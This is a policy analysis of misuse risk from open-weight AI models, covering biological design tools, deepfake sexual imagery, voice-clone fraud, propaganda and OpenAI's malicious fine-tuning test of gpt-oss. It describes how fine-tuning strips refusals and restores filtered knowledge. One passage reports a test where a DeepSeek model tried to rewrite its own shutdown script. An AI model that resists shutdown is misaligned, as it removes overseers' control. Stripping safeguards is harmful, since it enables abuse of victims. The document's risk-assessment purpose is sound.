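Biological design models are AI models that can predict what a change to a protein or DNA sequence will do, or propose new sequences. They are useful for developing medicines and vaccines, but the user has to know what to ask for, how to judge a design and how to test it. They are therefore more likely to extend what experts can do than to turn novices into attackers.

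Many of these models are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Researchers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of those they classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Tools with more potential for misuse were no less accessible than others, so developers do not seem to have based their decisions about openness on danger.

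Developers can leave dangerous data out of training, as *Deep Ignorance* did for language models, but experts may be able to add some of it back through fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues report that researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on data from human viruses, which its developers had excluded, and recovered a modest ability to predict one harmful trait. The fine-tuning required expertise and suitable data.

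Researchers used Evo models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) argues that the researchers had trained the model so heavily on close relatives of one virus that its designs were not very novel. Chan and colleagues say that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in tests. They distinguish producing a working sequence from producing a dangerous organism.

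Language models could make design tools easier to use. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. A capable open model connected to an open design tool might help people with some biological training do work that once needed a specialist. Testing the model or the tool alone would not reveal this combined effect.

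### Judging a rare disaster

The case for precaution starts with the size of the possible harm. Suppose an attack would kill 10 million people. If a release raises the annual probability of that attack by one in 10,000, we should expect 1,000 more deaths a year on average. If it raises the probability by one in a million, we should expect ten. No trial of a few hundred people could distinguish between these two possibilities, although they might justify very different decisions.

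History does not provide a reliable estimate either. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not happened. The panel thought extrapolating from smaller, more common events might be possible. That works poorly for biological attacks, because there are few smaller attacks to learn from.

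Open release makes mistakes harder to correct. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They would judge it by what a well-resourced group could do with it after fine-tuning, because its developer cannot control how others modify it. This caution makes sense when a release could enable an irreversible disaster, but it could also keep useful models from researchers because of a threat that never develops.

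The opposing case is that physical bottlenecks are still the main obstacle. Most participants in the laboratory trial failed even though they had the equipment, the materials and eight weeks. Jia and colleagues also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, which they take as a sign that basic skills are within reach. Yet mass-casualty biological attacks have remained extremely rare, which suggests that something other than a lack of basic skills has prevented them. It could be the need for expertise beyond those basics, the difficulty of getting materials, or that very few people want to carry out such an attack.

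Earlier warnings about terrorists using weapons of mass destruction also give some reason for scepticism. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, discusses whether the history of hype about this threat holds lessons for today. But its account of the September 11 attacks shows the danger of complacency. The CIA had repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, and senior officials discounted the threat because they were preoccupied with hostile states.

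The bottleneck argument is strong evidence that novices currently pose little risk. It is weaker for people with some training, whom the laboratory trials have not tested, and could weaken further as models give better advice and laboratories automate more work. Precaution is therefore easier to justify for an open model that clearly improves the work of partly trained people than for one that only scores well on biology questions.

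### What evidence would count

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out which decisions could have led to it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

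A falsifiable prediction is specific enough for events to prove it wrong. It is better than a general warning that AI will make terrorism easier, which is consistent with almost any outcome. Still, predictions about how an attack will happen are hard to test until one occurs. Ten years without an attack would suggest that the risk was lower than many people feared, but it would not show whether the paper was right about how an attack would unfold.

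After an attack or a foiled plot, investigators would need to establish which model the attackers used and whether its weights were public. They would also need to know what the attackers could do beforehand and whether a closed model or a search engine would have been enough. An attacker's chat with an open model would be weak evidence of marginal risk if the model had only repeated a textbook. The evidence would be much stronger if the attackers had repeatedly failed at a step until the model corrected them.

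Researchers could test the bottleneck argument without waiting for an attack by repeating the laboratory trial with a current open model and including people with some biology training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, they would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the first trial. If few people in either group finished, the case that physical work is the main barrier would be much stronger. If the model doubled completion among partly trained people, developers would have good reason to withhold similar weights until they had better safeguards.

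In an account published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), a co-author of the first trial put its cost at $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $8 million. The co-author expects trials with teams of experts to be harder to run, although such teams may be the first to gain a dangerous ability.

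## Sexual imagery, fraud and propaganda

Making a convincing fake nude of a real person once took time and skill with editing software. Image models that anyone can download and adapt have removed most of that barrier. This wider access is already a reality for sexual imagery, while in biology it is still largely a forecast. Open models probably add less to the risk of fraud and propaganda, because fraudsters and propagandists can also use closed models, cheap labour and ordinary software, and producing the fake is often not the hardest part of their work.

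### How image models replaced editing skill

A text-to-image model learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures how words correspond to shapes, textures and objects. It can then combine things that never appeared together in those pictures. An abuser can put a real person in a sexual scene using the same ability that an advertiser uses to put a giraffe in a library.

A general image model can't produce a likeness of most private individuals, so users fine-tune it on photographs of the person they want to depict. The usual method, which can run on a good home computer, trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged. Anyone who downloads the file can then generate images of that person by typing a description. One person can therefore do the technical work for many users, as with removing a language model's refusals.

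*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 as a significant step-change, because people without technical expertise could also misuse them.

"Nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, require even less of the user. Many of those users are children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) cites a survey in which 12% of British 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. It also describes a wave of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of identifiable people) in South Korea in 2024, which affected more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military. More than 80% of the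 people arrested were teenagers. Probably few of them were skilled image editors, but the IWF does not identify the models they used, and an app can run on either an open or a closed model.

### Why offenders prefer local models

A company that hosts an image model, like one that hosts a language model, can block requests and close accounts, and police can ask for its records. When the model runs on a home computer, only the user sees the request and the picture.

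The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate child sexual abuse material. On some dark web forums, its analysts saw offenders warn one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and a few forums banned anyone who tried to use them. The offenders feared that a company's records could identify them. Hosted services therefore deter many of these offenders even when the filters are weak, so closed models are a poor substitute for open ones.

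People who do not expect the police to pursue them can more easily switch to a closed model. The IWF cites a January 2026 Guardian report on a study that found Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. "Sexualised" is a broad term, and the figure does not show how many of the images depicted real people. But Grok's users did not have to install or adapt anything, so an open model may offer casual abusers little that a closed one with weak safeguards does not.

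Third parties can put pressure on the company behind a hosted service. For example, Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind this kind of abuse. Apple cannot apply that pressure when someone runs a model on their own machine.

Developers can make abuse harder before they release an image model. Bengio and colleagues report that removing sexual content from training data is emerging as an effective way to make it harder to create intimate images without consent. They also cite a 2023 study that found hundreds of child abuse images in a public dataset used to train popular models, including Stable Diffusion. However, as with filtered language models, users can fine-tune a filtered image model on the kind of material that was removed and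 share the result.

### Models made to depict real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted adapted models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. The tag almost always meant that a model produced realistic images of a particular real person. By December 2024 they found 34,439 such models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times in about two years. Some of the people depicted were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

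Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded these models, which averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Almost half of the uploaders had shared a single model, while one had shared 975. Tips from other users totaled roughly $1,500, which suggests that most uploaders were not motivated by money.

The researchers also looked more closely at just over 2,000 deepfake models based on Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open image models. About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they could not measure how often people used the models for sexual content. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These tags are a poor guide to what the models were for, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide a model's purpose.

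The study also offers some evidence that a better open model can increase misuse even when criminals and abusers already have a usable one. Stable Diffusion had been public for two years when Flux came out in August 2024, and uploads of deepfake models jumped that month. By December, the Flux deepfake models that the researchers examined more closely had about 722,000 downloads on Civitai, compared with 759,000 for the Stable Diffusion ones, which had been accumulating downloads for much longer. The comparison is rough, because the researchers selected models by name and would have missed any whose names did not mention the model family. Some users may also have just switched from Stable Diffusion to Flux.

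The count covers only public models, and people also share models privately. The count also predates a change in Civitai's rules. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a May 2025 report that the site had banned content depicting real people. The ban could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The IWF counts images and videos rather than models. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of these were images, about 1% of all the abuse images the IWF recorded that year. The other 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

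IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that the total was 14% higher in 2025 than in 2024. This implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them images. If the two years are comparable, the number of images fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply.

The IWF then assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). 2025 was an unusually low year, but at the same pace the 2026 total would still be about 80% above the level implied for 2024. The new figure covers only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes, so it does not show whether videos kept increasing.

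These figures are probably too low. IWF analysts label an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, and the most realistic fakes may pass as photographs. Offenders also share material on encrypted networks that the IWF cannot see. Since analysts actively search for material, a change in where they look could also affect the trend.

The IWF bases its view that offenders prefer open models on forums where offenders discuss their tools; it does not trace each item to a particular model. IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* reports that, in 2024, free open-source software appeared to be behind many of the deepfake videos the organisation saw. More direct evidence comes from a dark web forum its analysts examined in December 2025, where 202 adapted models were available. Some reproduced the likenesses of children whose abuse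 police had already documented, so survivors can become victims again years after the original abuse ended.

The growth in videos is also an example of faster change, since police and moderators had about a year to prepare for a form of abuse that had barely existed. The IWF expects offenders with open tools to benefit from advances that first appear in closed models, which are several months ahead of open ones.

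| Source | What it counts | Figure | Link to open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF, 2025 | Realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos | 8,029 | Inferred from offenders' discussions |
| IWF, first half of 2026 | Realistic AI-generated abuse images | 6,310 | Not established for individual images |
| IWF, December 2025 | Adapted models on one dark web forum | 202 | Direct, but images not counted |
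| Hawkins and colleagues, to December 2024 | Public models tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439 | Direct, but images not counted |

Reports from victims are another measure, though they do not identify the model either. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says British children made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may have come from ordinary editing software. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent.

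There is strong evidence that open image models enable serious abuse, but weaker evidence about how much of all such abuse they cause. The evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding that the marginal risk is considerable.

### Voice cloning and scams

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Bengio and colleagues describe how fraudsters used voice clones or deepfakes to persuade executives to transfer millions, and how ordinary people sent smaller sums to someone who sounded like a relative. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

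Reported incidents are rising, but nobody has reliable figures for how often these scams happen or how much they cost. Companies and individuals may be too embarrassed to report them. Bengio and colleagues do not identify the models behind the frauds they describe, so the cases are evidence that AI can help fraudsters, but they don't show how much open weights add to the risk.

Staff who deal with online abuse, interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), also said generative AI can make scams faster and easier to carry out. One said the tools they had consistently seen were widely shared open-source models. But the interviews covered several kinds of abuse, so this remark is not good evidence about scams in particular.

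A fraudster who cannot run an open voice model can pay for a hosted one, hire a caller or send a text message instead. A hosted service may ban the account, but a fraudulent request can look innocent, since a film studio might also ask for a cloned voice reading a sentence about a late payment. An open model offers privacy and lower costs, which matter most to a gang that makes many calls.

The gang still has to find a victim, invent a plausible emergency and receive the money without getting caught. Defenders can intervene at each stage. An accounts clerk can foil even a perfect clone by hanging up and calling the director's usual number, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment. For now, voice cloning probably does more to help existing fraudsters than to create new ones.

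Open weights also make phishing messages and deepfakes harder to recognise and trace, according to Tse and colleagues. A company can attach labels or hidden watermarks to everything its hosted model produces, but users of an open model can remove them. This makes investigators' work harder, although labels give ordinary viewers only limited help. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%.

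### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do, often by hiding who is behind it. Language models can already write propaganda about as well as professionals. In an experiment with 8,221 participants that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI-written propaganda increased agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda increased it by 23 points. A model can therefore replace a writer, although its text was not more persuasive in this experiment.

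Stronger models are somewhat more persuasive. A study of nearly 77,000 people found that persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. An open model some months behind the best closed one should therefore be almost as useful to a propagandist, and releasing a slightly better open model should make little difference.

Unlike researchers, whose participants read whatever they are given, propagandists have to get people's attention, and that often costs more than writing the message. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign has $50,000 and pays $5 to write each post and $45 to put it in front of readers. It can afford 1,000 posts. A closed model that cut the writing cost to five cents would raise that to about 1,110, and a free open model would add only one more.

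The public evidence so far is consistent with this. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their services found little evidence that people widely shared the content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. But companies cannot see what people do with open models on their own machines, and moderators may miss AI-written text. The evidence that influence operations have struggled to reach people is therefore stronger than the evidence about which models they used.

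Conversations with AI may be a greater danger than mass-produced posts. Bengio and colleagues report that people who interact with AI for longer, and in more personal ways, are more likely to find it persuasive. An agency that once employed 50 people to chat with strangers could use AI to run thousands of conversations at once. It would still need convincing accounts and a way to start conversations, so AI would mostly help organisations that already run such operations to expand them.

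### When wider access dominates

Three conditions seem to decide whether an open model mainly creates new offenders or mainly helps existing ones.

| Condition | Sexual imagery | Voice-cloning scams | Influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill still needed | Very little | Deceiving victims and moving money | Building accounts and an audience |
| People willing to do it | Many, including schoolchildren | Fewer, mostly fraudsters | Few, mostly organised groups |
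| Defences after the fake exists | Weak | Call-backs and payment checks | Account removal and competing messages |
| Probable main effect | Wider access | Amplification | Amplification |

Wider access is most likely to be the dominant effect when all three conditions favour the newcomer. Many people might like to steal from a bank account, but most do not know how to hide the money afterwards, whereas a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only a photograph and a group chat.

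The defences differ because fraud and propaganda work only if somebody believes them, whereas a sexual image can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. Better detection therefore does little for the victim, and removing one copy does not stop someone from posting another. Detection still matters to the police, who have to work out whether an image shows a real child in danger and who lose time on every realistic fake.

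If criminals sold an app that chose victims, made the calls and laundered the money, committing fraud would take as little skill as using a nudify app does now. Wider access would then become the larger concern, and banks' payment checks would have to stop many more beginners.

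## Testing a model for misuse before its weights are released

A developer has to judge how criminals might use an open-weight model before any of them has it. The developer cannot withdraw published weights, so it has to test for problems before release that monitoring would otherwise reveal later.

### Testing what attackers could make

Developers have often assessed open models by measuring how reliably they refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this describes only the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. In their tests, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored higher than human experts.

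Tests of a hosted service can mislead in the same way. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. The test was about loss of control rather than misuse, but a criminal's downloaded copy would also lack the filters.

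A developer also has to consider that people may still be using the weights years later, with better tools, cheaper computing and training data that did not exist at release. They can merge the model with others or use it to train a new one. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary test results as a lower bound on what a modified model might do. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score, for example, rose sharply after Japan's AI Safety Institute adjusted its testing software. A developer can partly anticipate such gains by measuring how much a score improves with more training, more attempts and better tools.

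Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. In February 2026, even after extensive tests, the company could not confidently rule out that the model might help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction.

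### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In a malicious fine-tuning test, a developer trains its own model on harmful tasks to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 to find out whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create known biological threats.

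Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with good training software, suitable data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, which is more than most criminals have, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on advanced chips, which would cost about $10.5 million at the $5 an hour used earlier.

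The researchers first trained a copy of the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then specialised the model using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. For biology, it practised searching the web and answering specialist questions, and learned to spot errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. It could use the web for these too, but the researchers blocked sites with solutions.

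They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by defeating its safeguards.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
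| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, and about level with o3 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts and o3, but ahead of the other open models |

The model knew a great deal but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio ran four more biology tests, and the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

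Fine-tuning made little difference to cyber skills. On professional-level puzzles, the specialised model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its performance. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

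Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on a private machine when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

### Why OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so the company concluded that a skilled attacker could not raise gpt-oss to that level.

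On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what attackers could do. They had not fine-tuned the other open models or given them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. This would make the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss smaller than it appeared.

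The baseline for judging gpt-oss's marginal risk changed during the assessment. When SecureBio ran its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the best open model available, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with its fine-tuned model. Within weeks, these releases had reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

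### What the test could have missed

OpenAI may not have found the model's real limits. The training data it used was fairly small and contained no real unpublished software flaws, and the tools it gave the model were basic. It also did not try restoring the biology material it had filtered out before training. It tried several other ways to improve the cyber results, but none added more than four percentage points.

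METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, notes that the test did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. The test also excluded cases where nobody intends harm at first. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the result, which others could then modify further. A forecast for the model's whole life should include such cases, because legitimate companies can spend far more on improving a model than most criminals can.

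The choice of o3 as a yardstick is also open to question. Comparing an open model's scores with o3's helps to estimate its ability, but it cannot show that the two releases carry the same risk, because OpenAI still controlled access to o3. o3 was also close to the High level in biology itself. METR reports that it had beaten the expert benchmarks on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in published procedures. OpenAI's conclusion about biology therefore depended heavily on one kind of skill. One outside reviewer suggested dropping that test because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, saying that its removal would leave a major gap. OpenAI also added the test on unpublished procedures, which o3 failed too, so the conclusion did not rest on a single set of questions.

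OpenAI also set the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it. METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without those thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to the High level.

The outside review improved the test. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR considered five of its six most urgent ones fully implemented. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Transformer criticised the decision for lacking external oversight, a fair criticism if oversight means the power to stop a release. Its article also notes that DeepSeek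 and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

The comparison soon went out of date. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models of September 2026, and OpenAI's test included none of them. In 2025 no model could complete a simulated network attack unaided, but by November 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro could sometimes complete a harder one. The 2025 results remain reasonable evidence that OpenAI's release added little risk at the time, especially cyber risk, but they don't show whether a stronger model would be safe to release.

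OpenAI later reused the results for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that it had fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. It had added no biology or cyber data, so it concluded that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied. That is reasonable for a minor change, because OpenAI had already tried much more dangerous training in the original test. But attackers' tools improve even when the developer doesn't change the model, so such an estimate should be considered valid only for a limited time.

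### A framework for later releases

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, is meant to make this kind of testing a regular procedure. It covers open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models. Tse and colleagues divide the work into six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, reducing it, and governing the process.

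To set a threshold, they ask developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together create more risk than society can withstand. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens DNA orders and repairs software quickly, but unacceptable in one that does neither. An open release reaches both countries, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the weaker defences.

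Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step. Auditors should have full access to the weights and should try other kinds of tampering as well. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified copies | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra protections | Release in stages or restrict access |
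| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend release and reassess |

The framework addresses some of the criticisms of OpenAI's test. Under it, developers should repeat tests after material changes and periodically review whether small increases from successive releases have added up. But Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four considerations, leaving that to "holistic judgment". Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and developers would still be assessing their own products.

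Another weakness is that the framework recommends lighter measures for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. An open model can be far less capable than the closed models of late 2026 and still be more dangerous than any model available in 2025. The capability gap is useful for estimating marginal risk, but developers should not use it to decide how carefully to test for absolute danger.

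### What developers published in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American company, followed OpenAI's approach most closely. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. The company concluded that the modified versions provided no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and remained comparable to existing open models. It gave these conclusions in words rather than scores, so readers cannot check how close the comparison was.

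Chinese developers published more about their procedures than they had in 2025. Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, and Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of staged release. But they do not report the test results, and the release came before their framework, so it does not show how Z.ai would apply the three zones.

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy sets conditions on releasing model weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that the company will approve hosted services and open weights separately, so a model may pass for one and fail for the other. It will compare each model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. Separate approval is an improvement, since filters can make a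 hosted model look much safer than its weights. But the policy describes what DeepSeek intends to do, and it is not yet clear whether the company will hold back a model it wants to release.

The British and American governments ran the most informative misuse tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but they left the model's safeguards in place. The weights became public on 27 July, according to Forkast. Government testers are more independent, but they still have to test the model that attackers will have, which may have had its safeguards removed.

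### Choosing tests for each effect

OpenAI had different concerns about gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, its High level was about novices, so the risk was wider access. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers using AI to expand their operations, so the risk was amplification. In both cases they tested the model by itself. Such tests can estimate the most a model might offer, but they do not measure how much a person gains from using it.

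To measure amplification, researchers need to compare experts who have the new model with experts who have only the best existing tools. They should record how many experts succeed and the time and cost of each success. Such a trial can be fairly small if the model saves a lot of time. If experts' times typically vary by a factor of about two above or below the average, researchers would need about 17 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the time. The trial of partly trained biologists described earlier would need about 320 in each group, because so few people finish the work. However, experts are harder to recruit, and detecting smaller savings would require many more of them.

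Because open release gives more people access, researchers should run trials with novices, using a copy that experts have already modified, since real novices could get one too. Researchers also need to estimate what a novice would have to pay. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which would cost about $5 an hour to rent. Forkast gives the size of Kimi K3 as about 1.56 terabytes, so it would need at least 20 such chips, at a total of about $100 an hour or more. A novice might afford a few hours with either model, but only the smaller one would be cheap enough for weeks of trial and error. The still smaller gpt-oss-20b can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a developer worried about novices should test its smaller models as well as its largest.

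When change is faster, the developer should estimate when attackers would get a similar open model anyway and how long defenders need to prepare. To test their readiness, defenders could rehearse an attack with the new model, count the systems they cannot yet repair and measure how quickly fixes reach users. Thinking Machines considers defenders' readiness in its release decision, but acknowledges that it does not yet know how to measure that readiness.

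### One model, three possible decisions

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that is good at attacking routers and other equipment in small businesses. The developer expects a rival to release an equally capable open model in six months. It estimates that its own model would bring $30 million a year in benefits, and it compares the harm from releasing the model with the harm attackers can already do using existing tools. For simplicity, all the estimates in this example are exact.

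In the expert trial, the model cuts the time needed for a successful attack from 20 hours to 16. Skilled criminals could therefore carry out 25% more attacks in the same time. If they currently cause $40 million of damage a year, the release would add $10 million a year. If amplification were the only risk considered, the benefits would justify releasing the model immediately.

In the novice trial, by contrast, the share of novices who succeed rises from 1% to 6%. If 20,000 people each try once a year and each success causes $50,000 of damage, the release would add 1,000 successful attacks and $50 million of damage a year. If the developer considers only wider access, it should withhold the weights.

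The readiness check supports delaying the release. Manufacturers could fix most of the affected equipment in four months if they started now with private access to the model. The fixes would reduce the two groups' added harm from $60 million to $12 million a year.

| Decision | Benefits over six months | Added harm over six months | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $15 million | $22 million | –$7 million |
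| Release after four months | $5 million | $2 million | +$3 million |
| Withhold until the rival's release | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Delay is the best choice here because defenders can finish the repairs before the rival's model arrives in six months. If they needed eight months, releasing at any point before the rival would do more harm than good, and the developer should wait. If the rival's model were due next week, neither waiting nor withholding would prevent much harm, and the developer could do more good by helping manufacturers with their repairs.

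Expected harm would be a poor guide to whether to release a model that might enable a pandemic, as it is for other rare catastrophes. Vaccines or other defences might also not be ready within months. A developer with the same trial results in biology would have good reason to withhold the weights even if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm.

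## Measures outside the model

Defenders cannot recall a released model, but they can repair the systems it could be used to attack, control the materials and services that attackers need, and help police find offenders. Governments can also try to delay the next release. Stronger defences mainly counter amplification, control of materials and services counters wider access, and delaying releases and early warning counter faster change.

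### Shorter patch gaps

A software company can shorten the patch gap by updating its users more often or by keeping a fix out of public view until the update is ready. Suppose a browser company adds each fix to its public source code as soon as the fix is written, but updates the browser once a week. Each fix is then public for an average of three and a half days before any user can install it. Daily updates would cut the average wait to 12 hours, the time GLM-5.3 took to build its fastest Firefox exploit.

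Keeping the fix secret until release day would remove this wait, but many open-source projects do all their work in public, and secrets leak, as the PHP developers found in October.

Anthropic advises defenders to install patches faster. This works well against amplification, because an update that stops one attack also stops a thousand copies of it, whichever model built the exploit. Attackers will probably move to phones, routers and industrial equipment that get updates late, or use stolen passwords, as several ransomware affiliates already do. A company that patches within a day is still vulnerable to stolen passwords if its staff can log in with only a password.

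### Early access for defenders

Defenders can also use a strong closed model before attackers have an equally good open one, as the members of Project Glasswing did. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have long benefited from flaws that people could find but automated tools could not. An attacker could spend months looking for one such flaw, while a defender had to find them all. If a model makes every flaw easy to find, the attacker loses that advantage. An elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mozilla had seen the model find, which gives some hope that defenders will eventually run out of flaws to fix.

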